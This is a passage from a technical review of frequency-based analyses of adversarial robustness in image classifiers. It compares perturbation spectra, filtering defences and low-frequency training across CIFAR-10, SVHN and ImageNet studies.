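where r is +1 or −1 at random and v is the length of the noise, the same for every frequency. They treated each colour channel separately. The error rate at frequency (i, j) gives the colour of one point, and repeating the test for every frequency fills in a *Fourier heat map*, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

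On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test images, the standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at the higher frequencies but was slightly worse than the standard network at the very lowest. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 was also sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, but no adversarially trained network was included for comparison.

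The loss at low frequencies also affects accuracy on images with ordinary damage. Fog is mostly a low-frequency change, and on foggy CIFAR-10 images the standard network was 90.0% accurate and the adversarially trained one 72.6%. On images with shot noise, which has much more high-frequency power, the adversarially trained network did better, with 82.8% accuracy compared to 67.7%.

A heat map is only a rough guide to adversarial vulnerability. Its noise has length 4, eight times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the noise's sign and position are not chosen to cause errors. The fixed length also makes the network look more robust at low frequencies, which are at the centre of the map. Under the 1/f² rule, the standard deviation of a wave's amplitude across photographs is 16 times as large at one cycle as at 16 cycles. Noise of the same length is therefore a much smaller disturbance at one cycle,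 relative to the variation in the training images.

### The spectrum of a perturbation

To measure actual attacks, Yin's group ran PGD on every test image and kept the adversarial examples that the network misclassified. They subtracted the clean image from each one, took the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaged the amplitude at each frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\mathcal{F}(C(X) - X)[i,j]\right|\,\right]$$

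Here C(X) is the adversarial example made from X. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations had nearly the same average amplitude at every frequency. For the adversarially trained network, their average amplitude was highest at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

People describe the first result as both "evenly spread" and "high-frequency", and both are fair. A flat spectrum gives each wave equal power, so it has no peak at high frequencies. But most waves in an image have high frequencies, so the perturbation has a larger share of its power there than a photograph does. In a 32×32-pixel image, about 57% of a flat perturbation's power is at frequencies above 12 cycles per image, compared with about 12% for a natural image under the 1/f² rule.

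Some of the flatness could come from the attack. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which sharpens smooth patterns. If the gradient were a sine wave with three cycles across the image, the sign step would turn it into hard-edged stripes, with about 19% of their energy at nine cycles and above. A random starting point also adds a little noise with a flat spectrum. Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbations. Later groups got similar spectra with ℓ2 attacks, which don't take signs, so the sign step is probably not the main cause.

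Even a flat spectrum would not show that a network gets most of its evidence from high frequencies. In the Gaussian model, an ℓ2 attack moves the image against the classifier's weights, and each wave's weight is its class difference divided by its variance. For the perturbation to be flat, the weights must all be the same size, so the class difference must fall as 1/f², like the variance. Each wave's evidence is the squared difference divided by the variance, so it also falls as 1/f². Since the number of waves per octave grows as f², every octave provides the same amount of evidence. In a 32-pixel image, the octave from 8 to 16 cycles would get about three quarters of the perturbation's power while providing about a quarter of the evidence.

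The same model predicts the change after adversarial training. In the earlier two-wave example, frequency 16 has 99.6% of the power in an ℓ2 attack on the most accurate classifier, but only 26% after adversarial training.

For deep networks, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* makes the link between attack and network exact for a single small step. Its proof shows that the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient is the gradient with respect to the waves themselves:

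$$\nabla_{\mathcal{F}(x)} L = \mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)$$

The spectrum of the gradient therefore shows how sensitive the loss is to each frequency. PGD follows this gradient, and the measured spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched the gradient's spectrum. A perturbation's spectrum thus depends on the network under attack as well as the data.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had less high-frequency power than those against a standard one.

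### Why removing high frequencies is no defence

Blurring or JPEG-compressing every image before classifying it fails as a defence, even if perturbations against standard networks are rich in high frequencies. Several groups proposed JPEG compression because they assumed it discards high frequencies. Yin and colleagues explain the failure with a heat map showing that a standard network makes errors at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use the high ones will easily find errors at lower ones.

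The attacker can use ordinary PGD for this. Let L be a low-pass filter placed in front of the network. The filter is linear, so

$$L(x + \delta) = Lx + L\delta$$

The filter removes the high-frequency part of δ before it reaches the network, so that part has no effect on the loss. The gradient computed through the filter therefore has no high-frequency part, and an ℓ2 attack perturbs only the frequencies that the filter lets through.

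Filtering would work if the remaining frequencies were robust. In the two-wave example, the classifier that ignored frequency 16 was much more robust and only somewhat less accurate, but that example has nothing between frequencies 1 and 16. In a photograph, the frequencies just below the filter's cutoff are almost as easy to change as the ones it removed.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested attacks of this kind on ImageNet networks. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that builds an image from cosine waves, and let the attacker change only some of the waves. In one setting, the attacker could change only the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 waves, or about 18% of them. The targets included an adversarially trained network and the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each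 defence processed the image and then passed it to classifiers that included the same adversarially trained network.

Without a frequency limit, the attack worked much better against a standard network than against the adversarially trained one. When the attacker could use only low frequencies, the two networks were about equally vulnerable. The winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the robustness of these defences depended on the perturbations being high-frequency.

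These were early defences, and people could see the low-frequency perturbations at the competition's budget of 16/255. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group did not show this weakness, and Sharma and colleagues suggested this was because the images are too small to have a varied spectrum.

More recent networks can also be vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on models that process images and text together succeeded 79% of the time when limited to low frequencies and 82% when limited to high ones.

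### Attacks on one frequency at a time

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that researchers had generalized too far from CIFAR-10. They compared it with TinyImageNet and ImageNet by attacking each frequency separately. At every step, their version of PGD takes the DCT of the gradient, keeps only the chosen frequency, transforms the result back into pixels and takes the sign:

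$$\delta_f = \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(D^{-1}\left(D(\nabla_x L) \odot M\right)\right)$$

D is the DCT, and the mask M is 1 at the chosen frequency and 0 elsewhere. The sign step lets some power leak into other frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge, but their ℓ2 version has no such leakage. They numbered 64 frequencies from 0, the lowest, to 63. Lower accuracy under an attack on one frequency means the network is more vulnerable at that frequency.

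On CIFAR-10, attacks on high frequencies did the most damage to a standard ResNet-18, but after adversarial training, attacks on low frequencies did the most damage. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the standard networks were already most vulnerable at low-to-middle frequencies, and adversarial training improved accuracy under attack across the spectrum without changing the overall pattern. Adversarial training also shifted the gradients from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10. On the other datasets, the gradients started at low-to-middle frequencies and became more concentrated there.

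Maiya and colleagues then removed frequencies from the training images. They divided the 64 frequencies into four equal bands and, for each training image, set a random fraction of one band to zero. They tested the resulting networks on unfiltered images. With 90% of the lowest band dropped, accuracy fell by the following amounts:

| Dataset | Classes | Approximate loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
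| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 35% |

Dropping most of the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

The differences are large, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. A task with a thousand classes is harder than one with ten, and almost any damage to the training images would probably reduce accuracy more on the harder task. The random choice also means that each low frequency still appeared in about a tenth of the training images, and a CIFAR-10 network could have learned to use it from those.

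Their experiments with adversarial training are better evidence that the useful frequencies differ. They split each attack step into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, and gave the low-frequency part a weight λ:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{\text{high}})$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally made the trained network more robust and less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because the training attack no longer perturbed the high frequencies enough, and that network was vulnerable there. ImageNet networks also lost robustness at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to too little perturbation of frequencies just above mid-range, so the label "low-frequency" does not quite fit ImageNet either.

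### Image size and dataset

The contrast may simply be due to image size. A wave with 16 cycles across the image has the highest frequency possible in a CIFAR-10 image, but only a seventh of the highest frequency possible in an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. If networks used the same details of an object in both, such as a cat's stripes, those details would count as high-frequency in the CIFAR-10 image and low-frequency in the ImageNet one.

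Maiya and colleagues checked this by training new networks on shrunken TinyImageNet and ImageNet images. The gradients behaved as before, so they concluded that the dataset was responsible, not only the image size. They got the same pattern with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and with ℓ2 attacks.

SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, provides another check because its images are as small as CIFAR-10's. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, a standard CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies and a standard SVHN network to low ones. Standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and most sensitive to those in the middle. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets.

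The SVHN result counts against equating weak features with high frequencies. Li and Li found that standard SVHN networks, like standard CIFAR-10 networks, learn mainly non-robust features. If a standard SVHN network is sensitive mostly to low frequencies, many of those non-robust features are probably low-frequency.

The same study tested ResNet-50s on images after a low-pass filter had removed all frequencies above a cutoff. This shows how much of a network's accuracy depends on the higher frequencies when the images have no adversarial perturbations. The ImageNet test used 25 classes.

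| Dataset | Waves kept | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | 94.9% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 11 cycles | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 7 cycles | 24.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Up to 5 cycles | 18.6% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet subset | All | 84.6% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet subset | Up to 37 cycles | 77.2% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet subset | Up to 20 cycles | 54.2% | 54.3% |

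When CIFAR-10 images keep only the waves up to 5 cycles, the standard network loses 76 points of accuracy and the adversarially trained one loses 14. On the ImageNet subset, the two networks lose almost the same amount. The cutoffs, 5 cycles for CIFAR-10 and 37 for ImageNet, each keep about the lowest third of the frequencies along an axis, but the standard network loses only seven points on ImageNet.

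CIFAR-10's low frequencies do contain information, despite the collapse. The networks that Wang and Wu's group trained on only the waves up to 4 cycles reached 61.7% on whole images. A standard network collapses because it has also learned to depend on the finer waves, which blurring removes.

Whether adversarial training pushes networks towards low frequencies depends on the data. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reports that when the order of CIFAR-10's frequencies was reversed, perturbations against an adversarially trained network stayed at high frequencies throughout training.

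### Power per wave and power per octave

A recent result seems to contradict Maiya's account of ImageNet. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, attacked eleven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that the perturbations' power rose towards high frequencies in all of them. The result held for several perturbation budgets, for ℓ2 attacks and for a single-step attack.

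Much of the disagreement may come from how the two groups present power. Maiya's maps show the gradient's strength at each combination of frequency and direction. Shao and colleagues add together the waves of every direction at each frequency. There are more of these waves at higher frequencies, so a flat spectrum rises on their plot. In a 224-pixel image, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles has four times as many waves as the octave below it, and so four times the power if the spectrum is flat. Even if power per wave fell as 1/f, each octave would still have twice the power of the one below. Such a spectrum would look strongest at low frequencies on Maiya's map and at high frequencies on Shao's plot.

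*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* also adds up the waves at each distance. This explains why it found CIFAR-10 networks to be most sensitive to high frequencies, while Yin's group measured a flat spectrum. It does not fully explain why ImageNet networks peaked at middle frequencies in that study and at high ones in Shao's. Differences between the networks may account for the rest.

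Comparing a perturbation with the underlying image can also mislead in another way. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) split images into frequency bands with wavelets (short, localized waves) and measured how closely the clean and attacked versions matched in each band. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the match was worst in what the study calls the high-frequency part of the low-frequency bands. This consistency counts against a strong dependence on the dataset. But the match depends on both how much of the original image is in a band and how much the attacker added, so a band where photographs have little power will match poorly even if the perturbation is modest.

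### Swapping frequencies between clean and attacked images

A spectrum shows where a perturbation has power, but not which part of it causes the error. An attack could contain plenty of high-frequency power that does nothing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested this by exchanging frequencies between a clean image and its adversarial example. They took the low frequencies from the adversarial example and the rest from the clean image. With L as the low-pass filter, the merged image is

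$$L(x+\delta) + (x - Lx) = x + L\delta$$

The swap therefore leaves the photograph intact and adds only the low-frequency part of the perturbation. Reversing the roles of the two images adds only the high-frequency part. One can find the frequencies at which accuracy drops by moving the cutoff.

Chen and colleagues did this swap with a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Most of the damage came from the perturbation's middle and high frequencies in the standard network, and from the low and middle frequencies in the adversarially trained one. This confirms for CIFAR-10 that the power in the perturbation's spectrum causes the damage, and that adversarial training changes which frequencies are harmful. They did not repeat the swap on other datasets or on transformers.

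For their broader comparison, they used a simpler test and put whole adversarial examples through a low-pass filter. They made the examples with several attacks, including PGD with a budget of 8/255. As they raised the cutoff, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples rose to about 40% because more of the photograph's detail returned, then fell to zero because the perturbation returned too. At the lowest cutoffs, the networks were equally accurate on clean and adversarial images.

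Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out these frequencies can reduce a network's vulnerability. Their test does not support using filtering as a defence, because the attack targeted the network without the filter. An attacker who computed gradients through the filter would have no reason to perturb the frequencies it removes.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, behaved differently. Their accuracy on clean and adversarial images differed by 10 to 20 points even at low frequencies, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the perturbation's low and middle frequencies cause transformers' errors. However, this test blurs the photograph along with the perturbation. If transformers are less affected by blur, their accuracy on clean images will be higher at low cutoffs, which makes a larger gap possible.

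Other studies of transformers disagree with each other. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) also found that transformers rely more on low frequencies and on phase than convolutional networks do. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found that transformers resist high-frequency perturbations better. But in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), perturbations against a transformer spread across the whole spectrum, while those against two convolutional networks stayed near low frequencies. That study's attack looked for the smallest perturbation that works, whereas Chen's PGD attack could use perturbations of up to 8/255.

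Architecture therefore seems to affect the spectrum of the perturbations, although the direction of the effect is unclear from these studies. Two networks trained on the same photographs can be vulnerable at different frequencies, so the range of those frequencies can't depend only on the dataset's non-robust features.

### Inputs that a network classifies with confidence

All of these attacks start from a photograph and stay close to it, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and let the image change as much as necessary. For each CIFAR-10 class, they used gradient ascent to raise the network's probability for that class above 90%. They then measured the power spectrum of the resulting images, averaged over directions, and fitted a power law 1/f^α to it. For natural images, α is near 2.

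For a standard network, α was close to zero. The images it assigned to "cat" or "truck" with more than 90% confidence had the flat spectrum of white noise, and looked like noise to people. The more robust a network was, the steeper the spectrum of its images, but even for the most robust networks it was shallower than the 1/f² spectrum of natural images.

The flat spectrum is weaker evidence about standard networks than it appears, because the starting noise already had a flat spectrum. Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far the images moved from that noise. For the least robust networks the distance was close to zero, so the finished images were almost the same as the noise. This shows that a standard network needs very little structure to reach high confidence, but the structure need not have been high-frequency, since a small low-frequency pattern would hardly have changed the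 spectrum.

For the most robust networks, the squared distance reached about 600, more than the 512 expected between two random points in the same space. Gradient ascent had to rebuild the image almost completely, and the result had most of its power at low frequencies. A few of these images, such as a horse and a dog, were recognizable. This is independent evidence that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks need coarse structure to assign a class confidently.

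The images were still unnatural, despite their more natural spectrum. The directions in which they varied most overlapped with those of real photographs only slightly more than chance would predict, even for the most robust networks.

### Low-frequency perturbations without robustness

A network can lack robustness even when its adversarial perturbations are mostly low-frequency, so robustness requires more than ignoring high frequencies. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal representation of a diffusion model and attacked it with PGD on CIFAR-10. The perturbations had little high-frequency power and resembled those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard network did, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive at larger budgets.

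The perturbations of robust networks also do not simply shift from high frequencies to low ones. Shao and colleagues compared networks trained to imitate activity in regions of the human visual cortex, along with control networks. The robust ones had a smaller share of perturbation power between 56 and 112 cycles and a larger share below 3.5 cycles, as expected. But they also had a smaller share between 7 and 14 cycles and a larger one between 28 and 56. The rank correlation with robustness was strongest in the 28 to 56 band, at 0.98, compared with 0.87 below 3.5 cycles. When the experimenters steered networks towards low frequencies, robustness improved only modestly, even though the frequencies shifted much further than in the networks that imitated the cortex.

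## Training networks to rely on low frequencies

If the non-robust features of photographs were simply their high frequencies, a network that couldn't use high frequencies would be robust. Perturbation spectra can't test this, because they only describe networks that are already trained. Several groups have instead changed what networks learn, by penalising their use of fine detail, blurring their images or scrambling some of the frequencies, and then attacked the trained networks.

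### One penalty, three datasets

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, added two penalties to the usual classification loss. If f(x) is the list of class scores that the network gives an image x, and the low and high versions of x come from a low-pass and a high-pass filter, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_1 \left\|f(x) - f(x^{\text{low}})\right\|_2^2 + \lambda_2 \left\|f(x) - f(x^{\text{high}})\right\|_2^2$$

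The λ₁ penalty grows when removing the high frequencies changes the scores, so it favours answers that the network could also reach from low frequencies alone. The λ₂ penalty likewise favours answers that the network could reach from high frequencies alone. Setting λ₂ to zero leaves only the low-frequency constraint.

The experiments used networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and "Small ImageNet", a set of ten broad classes assembled for the study from ImageNet's 224-pixel photographs. The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, or about eight brightness steps. The table gives the best accuracy under attack across all the filter cutoffs tested.

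| Dataset | Low-frequency penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The penalty meaningfully improved robustness on SVHN. It yielded a score of 41%, compared with 54% for an adversarially trained network in the same tests, and left clean accuracy at 93% or higher. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, it gave no robustness at any cutoff.

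Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to which frequencies carry the label information in each dataset. When they filtered the test images, a standard SVHN network kept its accuracy under much heavier blurring than a standard CIFAR-10 network, and lost it sooner when they removed low frequencies. Networks trained on filtered images showed the same contrast. A house number is mostly a few broad strokes, so a low-frequency constraint changes little about how an SVHN network classifies images. In CIFAR-10 the useful information is spread across the spectrum, and the classification loss still favors using all of it.

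This can't be the whole explanation. The 41% came from a filter that kept waves up to about six cycles. With a cutoff of ten cycles, accuracy under attack on SVHN was 0%, although the digits and their spectrum were the same.

The penalty also places no limit on how the network responds to fine patterns that photographs don't contain, because it only compares the network's scores for a photograph with and without the photograph's own fine detail. An attacker can add such patterns, so we can't tell from the 0% on CIFAR-10 which frequencies the attack used. Bernhard and colleagues tried to fix this by applying the penalty to CIFAR-10 images that they had already blurred, and accuracy under attack rose to 11% at best. But for most of the possible filter pairs in that experiment, the penalty was always zero because the second filter kept everything the first had kept.

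The right-hand column of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that high frequencies are the fragile part. On Small ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 36% when the network also had to match its scores on high-pass images. In the best setting, it had to give the same scores from frequencies below 40 cycles as from those above 20. If attackers mainly exploited high frequencies, tying the scores to them should not have helped. Perhaps a network that can classify an image from either range depends less on any one range. The group ran standard checks for gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients are uninformative rather than because the network is robust. A stronger attack than PGD could still lower these figures.

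The results were similar when Bernhard and colleagues combined the penalties with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone gave 84% accuracy on clean images and 55% under attack. Adding the low-frequency penalty raised accuracy under attack to between 56% and 60% but lowered clean accuracy by two to five points. A high-frequency penalty with a cutoff of six cycles raised accuracy under attack to 60% without lowering clean accuracy. They think this is because adversarial training already shifts a network towards low frequencies.

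### Attacks that transfer between filtered and unfiltered networks

The same group also tested whether adversarial examples made for a standard network fool networks trained on filtered images, and vice versa. Each network trained on filtered images had its filter built in, so it could take ordinary images as input. If two networks share non-robust features, attacks on one should often work on the other.

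The results were similar on all three datasets. Attacks transferred less well between the low-pass network and the standard one, in both directions, as the filter removed more high frequencies. Attacks on the standard network transferred to the high-pass networks about equally well at every cutoff, leaving them with accuracies of roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet. But attacks made for a high-pass network became less effective against the standard network as the filter removed more low frequencies.

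Bernhard and colleagues conclude from the weak transfer to low-pass networks that the features a standard network shares with a low-pass network are mostly robust. But filtering alone explains part of the weak transfer. A perturbation against a standard CIFAR-10 network has a roughly flat spectrum, so a low-pass filter with a cutoff of two cycles, which keeps 16 of the 1,024 waves, keeps only 1.6% of the perturbation's power. A high-pass filter with a cutoff of 12 cycles keeps 44%. The low-pass network resists the attack because its filter removes nearly all of the perturbation, and this doesn't show whether the network would resist an attack designed for it.

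The last result is more useful. Perturbations made from high frequencies alone are much less effective against a standard network, so an effective attack on one seems to need a wide range of frequencies. The transfer may also be weaker because the high-pass network learned different fine details from those the standard network uses.

### Networks trained on blurred images

In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18s on low-pass-filtered images. They then attacked those networks directly, a step missing from the transfer tests, using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but a hundred classes, the filter kept a 16 × 16 square of frequencies, up to about eight cycles in each direction.

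| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass images | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 81.98% | 51.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.95% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low-pass images | 67.94% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 54.18% | 27.81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 60.48% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-pass images | 55.76% | 0.0% |
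| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 46.64% | 23.33% |

The low-pass networks learned to ignore fine detail. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 91.45% when the test images had only the 256 lowest-frequency waves and 92.03% when they had all 1,024. But the low-pass networks kept none of their accuracy under attack, while adversarially trained networks, which also rely on low frequencies, kept roughly half or more of theirs.

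Attacks on these networks succeeded with the same low frequencies that the networks had learned to use. The networks took unfiltered images at test time, so an attacker might also have succeeded with high-frequency patterns that training never taught them to suppress. But on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the spectra of the perturbations show a bright central square that matches the training filter. When Huang and colleagues added only part of a perturbation to the clean image, the low-frequency part caused most of the damage.

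A second objection is that a cutoff of eight cycles is too high, since adversarially trained networks seem to rely on even lower frequencies. With only an 8 × 8 square of waves left in the CIFAR-10 test images, the adversarially trained network classified 57.8% correctly, the low-pass network 45.3% and the standard network 17.9%. A lower cutoff might therefore help, but probably only a little, since by the variance argument a signal at eight cycles is only twice as hard to cancel as an equally informative one at 16.

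### Gains from blurring

Not every group found low frequencies useless as a defence. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) started from networks trained both to classify images and to imitate recordings from an animal's visual cortex. These networks are somewhat more robust than ordinary ones, and the group suspected that this was partly because they rely more on low frequencies.

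For a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation found to fool the network on each image averaged 1.34 brightness steps. Training the network to imitate mouse cortex raised this average to 3.09. It also moved the perturbations to lower frequencies. Half of their power lay below about 14 cycles for the ordinary network and below about 10 for the mouse-trained one.

They also made hybrid images that combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, and varied the cutoff between them. The ordinary network switched to the class of the low-frequency photograph once the cutoff reached about 8.4 cycles, while the mouse-trained network switched at about 5.9 cycles.

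To test the idea, Li and colleagues put a fixed Gaussian blur (σ = 1.5 pixels) in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network with the blur in place. They report that blurring defends against both adversarial attacks and ordinary image damage. A second network received only the 512 strongest of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components. Across 17 networks (these two, six ordinary ones and nine others trained for robustness), those whose adversarial perturbations lay at lower frequencies took larger perturbations to fool.

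This is compatible with the 0.05% that Huang and colleagues measured, because the two groups measured robustness differently. A network that fails at three brightness steps instead of 1.3 is more robust, but it will still misclassify almost everything at eight. For the mouse-trained network, eight steps is about three standard deviations above the average perturbation needed to make it fail.

The Gaussian model also gives a reason to expect little from blur. Blur with σ = 1.5 halves a wave with four cycles across a 32-pixel image and cuts one with eight cycles to about a sixteenth. An attacker's wave shrinks, but so does the photograph's own wave, by the same factor. If B is the blur, the class averages become ±Bμ and the covariance BΣBᵀ, and the most accurate classifier of the blurred image Bx has the score

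$$(B\mu)^\top (B\Sigma B^\top)^{-1} Bx = \mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

This is the score that the best classifier gives the sharp image. A linear classifier with enough data would amplify the faint waves again and be just as fragile as before, so any gain must come from real networks failing to undo the blur completely. Shao and colleagues also caution that a blur layer changes the gradients the attacker follows, so some of the apparent robustness may come from making the attacker's search harder.

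Frequency doesn't explain one of Li and colleagues' results. A VGG-19 trained to imitate monkey cortex on greyscale Tiny ImageNet needed perturbations of 2.64 steps instead of 1.93, but the half-power point of its perturbations fell only from about 20.2 to 19.6 cycles. They suggest that monkey cortex also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They also found that too much blur lowers accuracy on damaged images, and that frequency preference describes ImageNet networks less well than CIFAR-10 ones.

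In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced a network's first layers with a fixed layer that computes the DCT of each 8 × 8 block of pixels. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 0.003, which is less than one brightness step, this raised a DenseNet's accuracy under attack from 19.6% to 58.4%, but a ResNet-18's only from 60.8% to 62.7%. Liao and colleagues credit the low-frequency channels, but their layer passes on all 64 frequencies of every block, so the network can still use fine detail.

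### Removing weak waves instead of high ones

In the patch model, weak features are fragile because they are small. A training method that removed faint content at every frequency would match that model more closely than blurring does, and one group has tried something similar.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that changed during training roughly as a child's eyesight does. The images started out blurred, nearly colourless and low in visible contrast, and gradually became normal. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the program took the Fourier transform of each image and set to zero every wave whose power was below a certain fraction of the strongest wave's power. This fraction fell as the simulated child grew older.

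The full programme raised accuracy from 11% to 39% at the strongest PGD setting that Lu and colleagues tested. They then trained networks with only one of the three changes. Contrast contributed most to adversarial robustness, while blur mainly helped with blurred and JPEG-compressed images.

In a typical photograph, the waves below the contrast threshold are mostly high-frequency, so the threshold and blur overlap in what they remove. They differ where a fine pattern is strong, as in a window screen, or where a coarse one is faint. Since the threshold helped more than blur, the strength of a pattern may matter more than its frequency. The comparison isn't exact because the group did not match how much of the image the two treatments removed, or for how long. Adversarially trained networks also did well against the gradient-based attacks in the same study.

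### The human channel

Low frequencies may also be the wrong target. People, who are hard to fool, recognise objects by a band of middle frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues found that this band is one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found a band of about the same width for letters and striped patterns, so the group regards this "channel" as a general property of human object recognition. They suggested that narrowing a network's band to match might make the network more robust.

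Their own data on adversarial training suggest the opposite. In a series of ResNet-50s trained with increasing ℓ2 budgets, the band widened as robustness increased. Across all 76 networks, an adversarially trained one had the widest band, at almost six octaves.

That result may depend on how one measures the band. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images, and Subramanian's group reduced the contrast of every picture to 20% before adding noise. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, repeated the test on 48 ResNet-50s but measured how much accuracy each network lost relative to its own accuracy on the low-contrast images without noise. By this measure, the adversarially trained networks had the narrowest bands, and the correlation between bandwidth and robustness became negative. Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation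 between robustness and the centre of the band.

### Steering networks towards a band

Shao and colleagues tested both candidates, the low frequencies and the human channel, experimentally. They began with networks whose second-to-last layer had learned to match human brain scans from one of seven visual regions. Robustness rose with the region's position in the visual hierarchy, from the primary visual cortex to the temporal-occipital area. Networks trained on random signals, or on brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show this benefit.

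The robustness of these networks rose with the share of perturbation power at 28–56 cycles (ρ = 0.98) and below 3.5 cycles. These correlations come from only ten networks, but taken at face value, they suggest that a network should use the human channel and the lowest frequencies.

To find out whether this would cause robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes and scrambled the phases of all frequencies outside a chosen band. If φ is a wave's original phase, φ_r a random one, and M a number between 0 and 1 that is highest inside the band, the new phase is the angle of

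$$M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}$$

Scrambling preserves each wave's strength but, outside the band, puts its light and dark stripes in random places. The training images therefore still have plenty of energy at those frequencies, but that energy contains no outlines, so training discourages the network from relying on it. Ordinary filtering only removes the unwanted frequencies. The group scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, and trained five networks per condition. They then attacked the networks on unaltered photographs with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

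| Frequencies left intact | Robustness compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Worse, and worse still with the strong bias |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | About the same or slightly better |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Worse |

The steering worked, in that the perturbations against each network had more power in the band its training had left intact. So a share of power that is associated with robustness in brain-aligned networks was associated with fragility in networks that acquired it through this training. The variance argument predicts some of this, because it implies that a signal at 40 cycles is 20 times as easy to cancel as an equally informative one at two cycles.

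The reverse experiment gave a less one-sided result. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, and scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Both ranges therefore seem to support robustness, the lowest frequencies more strongly.

When training was matched, the networks steered towards low frequencies shifted two to four times as far in that direction as the brain-aligned networks. But the network steered to frequencies below 3.5 cycles was no more robust than any of the seven brain-aligned networks. A network steered with a mixture of blur widths was only as robust as one of them, which had hardly shifted towards low frequencies. When Shao and colleagues used ordinary filtered images in place of scrambled ones, they found no gain in robustness.

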